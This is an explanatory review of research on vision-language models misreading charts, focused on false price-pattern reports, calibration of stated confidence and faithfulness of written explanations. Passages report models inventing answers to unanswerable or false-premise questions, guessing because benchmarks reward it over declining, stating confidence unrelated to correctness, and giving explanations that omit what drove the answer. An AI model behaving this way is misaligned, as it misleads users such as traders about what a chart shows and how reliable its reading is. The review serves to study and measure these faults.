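Several models did well on FinChart-Bench's true/false statements but much worse on ChartHal's contradicted questions, even though both tests include false statements about charts. About half of the FinChart-Bench statements are false, and o4-mini judged 97.6 percent of all the statements correctly. At its default reasoning effort, it passed only 1.9 percent of ChartHal's contradicted questions. The corresponding figures are 95.1 and 1.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 93.9 and 6.7 percent for GPT-4o, and 97.3 and 49.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

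The results probably differ because the two tests set different tasks. In a true/false question, the model only has to check the statement, whereas in a contradicted question the statement is background to a request for something else, which the model can fulfil without checking the statement. ChartHal's scientific charts may also be harder to read, but that cannot be the main explanation. At the same setting, o4-mini got 67 percent of ChartHal's answerable questions right, so it could read many of the charts.

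A trader might therefore get a more reliable answer by asking "Is there a head-and-shoulders on this chart?" than by asking "Where is the head-and-shoulders?", though neither benchmark tested this on price patterns.

Models score much higher on unanswerable questions when told that they may decline. Wang and colleagues tested models on the unanswerable questions from CharXiv, an older benchmark and the source of ChartHal's charts, with and without an instruction to say so if a question had no answer. The instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 1.4 to 76.0 percent and the 7B version's from 18.0 to 56.6 percent.

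Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction makes models too ready to decline. That may be true, but every question in the experiment was unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have scored 100 percent. The experiment therefore can't show that the instruction has this effect or that the small model had noticed what was missing. Testing the same instruction on answerable questions would settle both points.

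### Speckle, blur and typing errors

People often upload a photo of a screen or a poor scan instead of a clean image. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by applying ten visual disturbances to the charts in ChartQA, a standard set of 2,500 questions, and five kinds of error to the text of the questions. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 5 percent of the true value.

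Each disturbance came in an easy, a middle and a hard version, based on a study with 42 people. The hard version was the most severe one at which at least one participant still answered correctly, so a low score there does not mean that a model did worse than a typical person. The table gives accuracy on the hard versions for two of the 13 models. (GPT-4o's low score on clean charts may partly reflect the scoring, which can penalise long answers.)

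| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Fading | 80.2 | 67.1 |
| Shadow and glare | 65.5 | 54.9 |
| Ink that spreads | 59.0 | 51.2 |
| Ink that does not take | 56.9 | 48.6 |
| Warping | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Out of focus | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| Paper texture | 39.4 | 33.2 |
| Chart shifted and rotated | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Speckle | 36.6 | 28.9 |
| Motion blur | 16.2 | 31.8 |

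Qwen's score fell most with motion blur, and GPT-4o's fell most with speckle. Among the easy disturbances, speckle lowered both models' scores by about 10 points, while none of the other nine lowered either score by more than 4. Fading had little effect, but only about 2 percent of the questions depended on telling colours apart, so it could matter more on a price chart with several coloured moving averages.

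The models trained specifically on charts were often the most fragile. TinyChart answered 83.6 percent of the questions correctly with clean charts, well ahead of GPT-4o, but its accuracy averaged 28.5 percent over the hard disturbances, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o.

Moured and colleagues found that errors in the question can lower scores as much as errors in the image. This was true of most of the general-purpose models at the easy level, where text errors lowered Qwen's score by 5.9 points and visual disturbances lowered it by 2.3. At the hard level, visual disturbances lowered Qwen's score about three times as much as text errors did.

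Adding extra letters to the question lowered accuracy least, and swapping words for similar ones lowered it most, to 68.4 percent for Qwen and 52.0 percent for GPT-4o. But a swapped word can change what the question means. In one example, "How many values in the More strict is below 50?" became "How many valuable in the Widest strict is below 50?" A model that doesn't give the original answer to the altered question may have read both the question and the chart correctly.

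### Answers without a chart

Some of the disturbances accidentally made questions unanswerable. When a shift pushed the relevant part of a chart out of the picture, the models typically made up a plausible answer, guessed a number from the question, or used something they had learned in training.

Moured and colleagues then replaced every chart with a solid black image. Four of the best models still answered between 8 and 18 percent of the questions correctly. One question asked for the missing number in the sequence 24, blank, 32, 33, 42. Most models guessed between 28 and 30, which counted as correct because the answer was 29. Another asked for the leading cause of death in the United States, and the models often gave the right answer, heart disease, from memory.

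The study does not report how many of the remaining answers were invented and how many were refusals, so the test does not give a hallucination rate. The prompt also told at least one model, LLaVA-OneVision, to answer with a single word, which made refusing harder. Still, the right answers show that a correct answer on an ordinary benchmark does not prove that the model read the chart.

A model can make up more in a summary than in a one-word answer. When Moured and colleagues asked three chart-specific models to summarise disturbed charts, the output included false facts, repeated phrases and nonsense such as a file name. They looked at more than 50 cases but do not say how many contained a false fact.

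Training data may encourage models to invent details even when the chart is clear. Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) point out in *ChartCap* that captions in existing datasets often include information that can't be inferred from the chart. For example, a caption might attribute a fall in sales to a strike that the chart doesn't mention, and a model trained on many such captions could learn to make up explanations. *ChartCap* provides 565,000 real charts with captions meant to leave out such information.

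A good test of factual claims about charts would include "insufficient evidence" as a possible answer. *ClimateViz* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its 49,862 claims about 2,896 scientific charts as "support", "refute" or "not enough information". A similar collection for price charts could include claims such as "this is a double bottom" and "the price will rise".

### High scores in late 2026

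Newer models score far higher on general chart benchmarks. CharXiv's public questions cover 1,000 charts from scientific papers. Each chart has four questions about basic elements and one that requires reasoning, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, lists a best score of 95.3 percent on all 5,000 questions. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported 89.0 percent on the reasoning questions alone for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to the tracking site LLM Reference.

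Models score lower on chart questions that are not public. Mercor also runs a private, extended version of CharXiv, on which GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 percent, compared with 94.6 percent on the original. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 92.1 to 82.9 percent. The private questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public ones in training.

Specialist charts are harder still. Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, covers graphics that professionals use, including candlestick charts.

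| Model | Chartography score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got less than half of this benchmark right, although it scored 92.1 percent on the public CharXiv questions. The candlestick charts have no separate score, so they could be easier or harder than the rest.

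None of these figures measures how often a model would report something that is not on the chart. CharXiv includes some unanswerable questions, but its prompt offers "not applicable" as a possible answer. A benchmark with only answerable questions cannot detect the problem, and it favours models that never decline, because they sometimes earn points by guessing where a refusal would earn none.

Testing a model only on charts that contain a pattern is most misleading when the pattern is rare. Suppose a trader asks a model to find head-and-shoulders patterns in 100 charts, 10 of which contain one. The model finds 95 percent of the real ones, or 9.5 on average. It also reports one on 70 percent of the other 90 charts, which is roughly GPT-5's failure rate on ChartHal's questions about things absent from the chart. That makes 63 false reports, so 87 percent of the patterns it reports do not exist.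 The same model would score 95 percent on a benchmark made up of only the 10 charts with the pattern.

Newer models may invent much less. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* (August 2026) asked models about figures that were missing from long text documents. GPT-5.5 handled 98.1 percent of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 percent. If those rates held for the trader's 100 charts, about 15 percent of the patterns named by GPT-5.5 and about 64 percent of those named by Opus 4.8 would be false. They may not hold, because a model can search a text for a figure by name, but a head-and-shoulders pattern isn't labeled on a chart.

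## Stated confidence and written explanations

A model that reports false patterns could still be useful if it gave them lower confidence than real ones, or if its explanations exposed the mistakes. Three faults can prevent this. The stated confidence may be too high, so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right only 70 percent of the time. It may be unrelated to correctness, so that false double bottoms get the same 90 percent as real ones. Or the explanation may leave out what led to the answer, so that a reader who checks the explanation can still miss the mistake.

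No published study appears to have measured these faults on named chart patterns. Antonov correlates confidence with whether trades made money. The evidence comes from share forecasts and other kinds of questions, mostly with models that newer ones have replaced.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. In an invented example, two models each read 100 charts and get 60 right.

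| Model | Stated confidence | Readings | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 |
| A | 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 |
| A | 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 |
| B | 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

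Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The ECE is 20 points for both models, but only Model A's confidence is informative. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure brings the ECE to zero for both models. A user can still tell from Model A's adjusted figures which readings are more likely to be right, but Model B's are "60 percent" on every chart.

AUROC, another name for the AUC used for Wang's charts, measures this difference. Here it compares the stated confidence of right and wrong answers. Model A's AUROC is 0.64 and Model B's is 0.5, the value expected when stated confidence is unrelated to correctness.

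A small gap between average confidence and accuracy can also hide large errors in opposite directions. One model in *UniJev* (2026) had an average confidence of 75.3 percent and an accuracy of 79.2 percent. But it was underconfident on about half of the image questions, where its confidence was between 90 and 95 percent and it was nearly always right. It was overconfident on the few text answers to which it gave a confidence above 95 percent, since only 70 percent of them were right.

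### GPT-4o's share rankings

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,283 weekly contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by expected performance over the next week. In one version, GPT-4o received a table of each share's weekly returns over the previous 12 weeks. In another, it received ten candlestick charts of daily prices over the same period, each rescaled to start at 100.

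The table below shows what happened when a share's return in a given week was 10 percentage points higher. The middle columns show how many places higher GPT-4o ranked the share, and the last column shows the change in its actual return over the forecast week.

| Week of the higher return | Places, from returns table | Places, from charts | Actual return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week before | 3.9 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
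| 2 weeks before | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 weeks before | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 weeks before | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In both formats, GPT-4o extrapolated recent gains, while actual returns tended to reverse. The exceptions were the most recent week's return, which had no clear relationship to the return that followed, and gains from six and seven weeks before, which tended to precede further gains.

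GPT-4o relied mostly on the last week when given the returns table, but gave weight to most of the 12 weeks when given the charts, which is closer to following the overall slope. But past weekly returns explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in its chart rankings, compared with 35.3 percent for its table rankings. Chen and colleagues point out that weekly returns may be hard to infer from daily candles. GPT-4o also had to match ten images to ten file names, and any mix-ups would have made the rankings noisier. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o leaned towards recent gains, but not that it read the charts accurately.

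The prompt with the returns table also included the question "How confident are you about the ranking?" GPT-4o's average answer was 0.73, and adjusting the forecasts for its confidence did not make them more accurate. This suggests that its stated confidence was unrelated to the quality of the ranking. Whether 0.73 was too high is harder to judge, because the prompt did not define a correct ranking. If it meant getting all ten shares in the right order, 0.73 was almost certainly too high, because there are 3.6 million possible orders. The prompt with the charts did not include a question about confidence, so the 0.73 is not evidence about chart reading.

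### Ranges that were too narrow

In another of the study's tests, GPT-4o received a table of up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and had to give a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the next month's return. The test covered 500 combinations of a share and a month between 1926 and 2023. Among the 485 usable answers, the range contained the actual return 69.3 percent of the time. A simple rule that cut off the highest and lowest tenths of the share's past returns came closer to 80 percent, at 78.0 percent.

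Returns were above GPT-4o's range 19.3 percent of the time and below it 11.4 percent of the time. Yet its average forecast was too high, at 2.0 percent a month compared with an actual return of 1.1 percent. The forecasts were too high for a typical month but underestimated how often a share has a very good one.

The size of the problem is uncertain. In a September 2024 version of the study, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 combinations, and GPT-4o's ranges contained the actual return 76.9 percent of the time. The simple rule scored 79.0 percent on that sample, about the same as on the later one, so the choice of shares and months probably does not explain GPT-4o's drop to 69.3 percent, though a change in the model might.

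### The same history drawn two ways

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the type of chart affects the forecast. They drew the last 12 months of each share's history either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. GPT-4o's forecasts for the next month were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return bars, even though the underlying data were the same. That difference is larger than the shares' average monthly return.

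Checks with other models used tables instead of charts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received monthly returns for the S&P 500 and forecast whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. They extrapolated much as GPT-4o did, and their forecasts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67, respectively.

On the same task, one prompt reduced GPT-4o's extrapolation by about 30 percent, lowering the weight it gave to the latest month from 9.17 to 6.21. The prompt summarised research showing that investors wrongly expect trends to continue, and told GPT-4o to consider whether the recent returns were likely to reverse. With a general instruction to avoid human biases, the weight rose slightly to 9.65. Past monthly returns had no detectable relation to the market's next six months, so even the reduced weight was unjustified.

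When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its 438 market forecasts, the main reason it gave was that recent returns had been positive. The forecasts were also statistically related to recent returns, so this reason seems to have influenced them. It was a poor reason, but users could see it in the explanation and discount the forecast.

### Confidence on image and table questions

*VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese questions about images, had each model choose an answer and then state its confidence in it.

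| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 33.8 |
| o3 | 56.7% | 17.7 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini were far too confident, but o3 was not confident enough. Gemini must have answered at least 59 percent of the questions correctly, because the expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. o3 was more accurate than Gemini, yet its average confidence was only 57 percent.

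The clearest example of confidence unrelated to correctness comes from questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence averaged 99.5 percent, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.522, barely better than chance. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would bring the average closer to the model's accuracy but would not help a user find the wrong answers.

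Two 2026 studies of language models disagree about whether overconfidence is a general problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88 percent and a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, which was stronger for reasoning models. Overconfidence increased on harder questions, so models may also be more overconfident about chart details they find difficult.

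*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference in models' confidence between right and wrong answers. Models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user supplied them but as high as 60 percent when they were presented as the model's own. Asking a model how sure it is of a pattern it has just named may therefore give an inflated figure.

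### Guessing instead of declining

Some of the best current models often guess when they do not know a fact. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, which include those it declines. A model with a rate of 59 percent that got 60 out of 100 questions right would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline about 16.

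Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in late October, so earlier rates may not be comparable.

A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers on this test than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. But the test covers facts rather than charts, and recognising that you don't know a date is a different task from noticing that a chart has no second trough, so the rates do not measure how often these models would name a pattern that isn't there.

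### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that stated confidence mostly did not reflect how well that reasoning went. They tested small open VLMs on ten sets of image questions, mainly about mathematics and logic.

One test hid the model's written reasoning from it just before it stated its confidence. The table shows how much higher its confidence was when it could see the reasoning than when it couldn't. "Trained" refers to *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that trains a model to give separate confidence figures for what it sees and for its reasoning. The method combines the two figures, a and b, as 2ab/(a + b), so 90 percent for seeing and 50 percent for reasoning give 64 percent overall.

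| Model | ECE (points) | AUROC | Effect of visible reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2 | 0.537 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 11.6 | 0.764 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 0.561 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 8.1 | 0.768 | −1.8 |

Before training, the models were overconfident and their confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. Training greatly reduced both faults, but it did not make confidence depend more on the reasoning. The trained models were slightly more confident when they could not see the reasoning.

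Yang and colleagues also looked for expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5 percent of the 4B model's responses before training and 57.2 percent afterwards. Stated confidence changed by no more than two points around 78.5 percent of these remarks before training and 49.0 percent afterwards. Neither version became consistently less confident after expressing doubt, so a hesitant explanation doesn't necessarily come with low stated confidence.

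In another test, the researchers planted a single error in the description of the image, the reasoning or the final answer. On average, the models were only 5 to 8 points more confident in the correct version, and their confidence changed least when the error was in the description. But the final answer was still correct when the error was in the description or the reasoning, so a model that checked the answer directly against the image would have had good reason to stay confident. The test may therefore make the models look less careful than they were.

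A confidence figure can be useful even if it doesn't reflect the model's written reasoning. After training, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones about 76 percent of the time. The confidence figure might depend on how hard the question looks, for example. That would help a user decide which charts to check, but a high figure would not mean that the model had found the troughs it described.

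### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can describe a chart accurately without being the reason for the answer. A model might correctly describe two level troughs but base its forecast on the chart's overall slope. A model can also reason correctly from a misread chart, as Claude did when it misplaced a trough in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A reader who checked the trough would have found that error.

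*Journey Before Destination* (2025) shows that whether a model's answer is correct is a poor guide to whether each step of its reasoning matches the image. For instance, a model can describe an image correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation names what drove its answer by removing something from the image and seeing how the answer changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with eight open vision-language models and more than 5,000 pairs of photographs that were identical except for one object. For each pair, the researchers measured how much removing the object shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, and used another model to check whether the explanations mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what drove the answer, they should mention an object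 more often when removing it causes a larger shift.

Mentioning the object correlated only weakly with the size of the shift. When models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlation averaged 0.303 on one set of photographs and 0.264 on the other. When they reasoned before answering, it was only 0.200 and 0.129. This is surprising, because only reasoning written before an answer can influence it.

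Part of the difference may come from noise. The researchers had the editing software redraw 500 images without removing anything. In the one model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, redrawing alone caused a shift 36 percent as large as removing an object did when the model answered first, and 57 percent as large when it reasoned first. Shifts unrelated to the object would lower the correlation even if the explanations were accurate.

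*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the reasoning of models that mix words with visual material from the image. Changing the words often changed the answer, but changing the visual material had almost no effect. A model may therefore display part of an image as evidence while hardly using it to reach its answer.

None of these experiments on explanations used price charts. The closest evidence for candlestick charts is Wang's cited-evidence score, which was near zero for all seven models in the main comparison.

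## Why models report patterns that are not there

No published study appears to have traced a false double bottom to its cause inside a model. Researchers have proposed at least five causes but have tested most of them on photographs, text or general charts, not price charts.

| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses fine detail | Misread values and dates | Misreading shown on charts; where the detail goes missing, tested only on other images |
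| Expectation overrides the image | Pictures that defy common sense; misspelt text | Shown on other images |
| The question presupposes the pattern | Unanswerable chart questions; photographs with a false count in the prompt | Shown on general charts and other images |
| Training rewards guessing | Mathematical argument; scoring rules of text benchmarks | Conjecture for charts |
| Market commentary seldom reports "no pattern" | None | Conjecture |

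### The pixels that decide a double bottom

In borderline cases, whether a chart shows a double bottom depends on about a dozen pixels. Lo and colleagues' rule requires both lows to be within 1.5 percent of their average. Suppose a chart's price panel is 500 pixels high and covers prices from 90 to 130, so that each unit of price takes up 12.5 pixels. Lows at 100 and 103 are then about 38 pixels apart and pass, while lows at 100 and 104 are 50 pixels apart and fail.

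Many models merge neighbouring patches before the language model receives them. Qwen2.5-VL combines four 14-pixel patches into a square 28 pixels across, and Qwen3-VL combines four 16-pixel patches into one 32 pixels across. The 19-pixel tolerance is wider than a single patch but narrower than a merged square.

The encoder can still represent that difference. A colour patch of 14 by 14 pixels contains 588 numbers, and the encoder typically turns it into a vector of more than a thousand. That vector is large enough to record where in the patch a wick ends, and the network can learn to keep that information if doing so improves its performance in training.

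Shrinking an image removes detail. LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, scales every image to fit a 336-by-336-pixel square, which would reduce the tolerance on a 1,200-pixel-wide chart from 19 pixels to about five. A wider price range also reduces the tolerance. If the same 500-pixel panel covered prices from 50 to 250, the tolerance would be less than four pixels.

Lost detail could explain why a model reports a double bottom when the two lows are at 100 and 104. It doesn't explain well why a model would report one on a chart that climbs steadily, because that chart has no second low to misjudge.

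### Lost by the encoder or ignored by the language model

*Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that VLMs miss simple visual details. It tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven easy tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap. The models averaged about 58 percent accuracy and did far better when the shapes were well separated.

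Newer models still make errors on fine detail. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on photographs, with a separate task for each suspected cause of hallucination. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 69 percent of the questions about counting crowded objects and 80 percent of those about small differences between two pictures. It did worse when a photograph had been edited to remove something normally present, such as the wheels of a skateboard (48 percent), or to give an object an unusual property (56 percent). The tasks may not be equally hard, but difficulty seeing fine detail does not seem to be this model's main problem.

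Several experiments suggest that the encoder often preserves the detail but the language model fails to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoders' output and found that it contained enough information to solve the tasks in their study. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared reading the encoder's output directly with asking the complete model, on tasks such as judging depth. Reading the output directly worked much better, and the complete model often did little better than chance.

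An experiment on what happens inside the language model is less conclusive. A language model processes its input in layers, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each layer draws on each part of the input. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. Attention to the image stayed high as the wrong answer formed, so the error probably didn't come from giving the image too little weight.

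Cao and colleagues also looked at a larger set of wrong answers. In 43 percent of cases, the layer at which attention varied most smoothly across the image favoured the correct answer, which they interpret as the correct answer emerging briefly before later layers overwrite it. But these were wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, so any layer that favoured the opposite answer counted as correct. Random guessing would have been correct about 50 percent of the time.

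Mercor (2026) asked three models for the dollar gap between the two trend lines of a rising wedge, a named price pattern, at the point where a trader would enter. All three correctly answered $4.00 when given the information as text. With only the chart image, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still right, but GPT-5.4 answered $4.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered $2.00. The models could evidently do the calculation, so the errors came from reading the chart. Claude measured from the wrong point, and a sharper image might not have prevented this.

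### Expectation overriding the image

A model can also report what is usual instead of what is in the picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CDH-Bench* with 300 pairs of generated images. Each pair has one image that defies common sense, such as a hand with six fingers, and a closely matched ordinary version. The multiple-choice options included the right answer, the answer for the other image in the pair, and two more wrong answers. The table shows the percentage correct on each kind of image, and how many of the errors on unusual images gave the usual answer.

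| Model | Unusual image | Ordinary image | Errors that gave the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 89.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 74.4 | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.7 | 94.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 64.7 | 91.7 | 77.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.7 | 94.0 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3 | 94.3 | 78.6 |

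If the errors had been random, about a third would have matched the usual answer. For every model, well over half did.

The benchmark's yes/no version is weaker evidence. Its published example questions ask whether the usual state holds, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so the right answer is "yes" for the ordinary image and "no" for the unusual one. A model that tended to answer "yes" would show the same drop in accuracy on unusual images, even if prior knowledge about chickens had no effect on its answers.

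Models sometimes read images better when they reason before answering. Averaged over both question formats, the version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons first got 58 percent of the unusual images right, and the ordinary version got 51 percent. In *ReactBench*, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised scores on objects with unusual properties for eight of nine Qwen and InternVL models, but it lowered all nine models' scores on counting crowded objects and on spotting differences between pictures. Antonov's pattern test had reasoning switched off, and these results suggest that turning it on could have helped in some ways and hurt in others.

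A similar effect occurs with text. In the Amazon study *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 documents and had models transcribe the pages. They shuffled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters in others for similar-looking ones ("stsnbard"), and replaced the rest with random strings.

When Qwen3-VL-235B got an altered word wrong in the scientific papers, it often wrote the original word. It did so in 80 percent of these errors when the letters looked similar, 69 percent when they were shuffled, and less than 1 percent when they were random. The closer the altered word was to a familiar one, the more often the model restored it. The model may have corrected some of these words to be helpful, since the prompt included an instruction not to add text but none to keep spelling mistakes.

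The analogy with six-fingered hands suggests that a model is more likely to report a double bottom in a chart that almost forms one than in a chart that looks nothing like it, but the analogy is loose. A six-fingered hand contradicts something true of nearly all hands, while a chart with only one low is normal. A model would expect a double bottom only if it had learned that charts with a dip are usually called double bottoms.

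Expectations are also often useful. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that weakening them for all images could correct errors on unusual images but cause new ones on ordinary images. A model with no expectations about charts might miss a real double bottom that is slightly untidy.

### Questions that presuppose an answer

A user who asks "Where is the double bottom?" implies that the chart has one. The ChartHal results showed that models often fail to object to false premises about charts. Experiments on photographs help explain why.

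In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked small open models four questions about each photograph. For a baseball scene, the first three were whether it contained a baseball bat (present), a statue (which would be out of place) and a baseball cap (plausible but absent). The fourth was "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", and a good answer had to point out that there was no cap. The table gives the percentage of good answers on one of the two sets of photographs.

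| Model | Object present | Unlikely object absent | Plausible object absent | Question presupposes the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Every model did worse when the absent object was plausible, and worse again when the question assumed it was there. InternVL3.5 correctly said 65 percent of the time that the plausible object was absent, but it challenged the question that assumed the object was there only 42 percent of the time. Software assigned the labels, so some objects labeled absent may have been in the picture. Such errors could explain part of the drop in the third column, but not the further drop in the last column, because both questions are about the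 same object.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked inside three models of about 7 billion parameters to find why they repeat false information from a prompt. The prompts overstated the number of objects in a picture, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when the photograph showed three. The models repeated the false number in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases when the picture showed two to four objects, and in up to 80 or 90 percent when it showed more. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

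The models were also less sure of their counts when there were more objects, and they tended to copy the prompt more when they were less sure. This correlation was moderate in two models and weak in LLaVA-OneVision. If the same holds for charts, a false premise would mislead models most when the pattern is hardest to judge.

The researchers then disabled individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another, to find those whose removal made a model give the true count. They switched off the three heads whose removal helped most in Qwen2-VL, and the top ten in each of the other models. As a control, they switched off the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers.

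| Model | Repeated the false count | Same, random heads off | Same, selected heads off | True count, before | True count, selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

The models were right 77 to 80 percent of the time when asked directly how many objects there were. With the selected heads turned off, they gave the true count nearly as often even when the prompt was misleading. The visual information had therefore reached the language model, but copying from the prompt had overridden it.

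Switching off the same heads also reduced the copying of false colours, so their effect is not limited to numbers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision components but are built on the same language model, and the two most influential heads were the same in both. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model. It is not known whether larger models work this way or whether the same heads matter for charts.

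### Training that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because tests and training reward them for it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

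They also argue that a model can be expected to make some false statements even before it trains on such rewards. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so producing them must be at least as hard as sorting them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate at sorting. A model that can't tell real double bottoms from false ones would therefore tend to report some false ones, unless later training taught it to decline to answer.

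OpenAI, where three of the paper's four researchers worked, used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate the effect of scoring. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

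The argument applies to charts only if the training questions nearly always have a pattern to find. When a chart has no pattern, "no pattern" is a correct answer and earns a point, so training on such charts would not favour inventing one. Companies do not publish enough about their training for anyone to check this, though many public chart benchmarks, such as FinChart-Bench, contain only questions that have an answer.

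Learning to decline factual questions may also not carry over to charts. On ChartHal's questions about absent information, GPT-5-mini did barely better than o4-mini.

In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield largely accepted the paper's diagnosis but doubted that companies would act on it, because users might abandon a chatbot that often admitted it did not know. If so, commercial pressure favors giving an answer over admitting uncertainty, as the benchmarks do. A trader who uploads a chart probably wants a reading of it and may see "there is nothing here" as a failure to help.

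### Commentary that always finds something

Models learn about chart patterns partly from published market commentary, and analysts have little reason to publish a chart that shows no pattern. If most charts in the training data come with a pattern name, a model could learn to name a pattern for any chart it is given. This is a conjecture, since no published study appears to have counted how often commentary reports no pattern, or to have compared models trained with and without such examples.

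An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model detects two dips on a chart, and that two dips appear on 90 percent of charts with a double bottom and 30 percent of charts without one. If 10 percent of all charts contain a double bottom, the chance that this one does is 25 percent:

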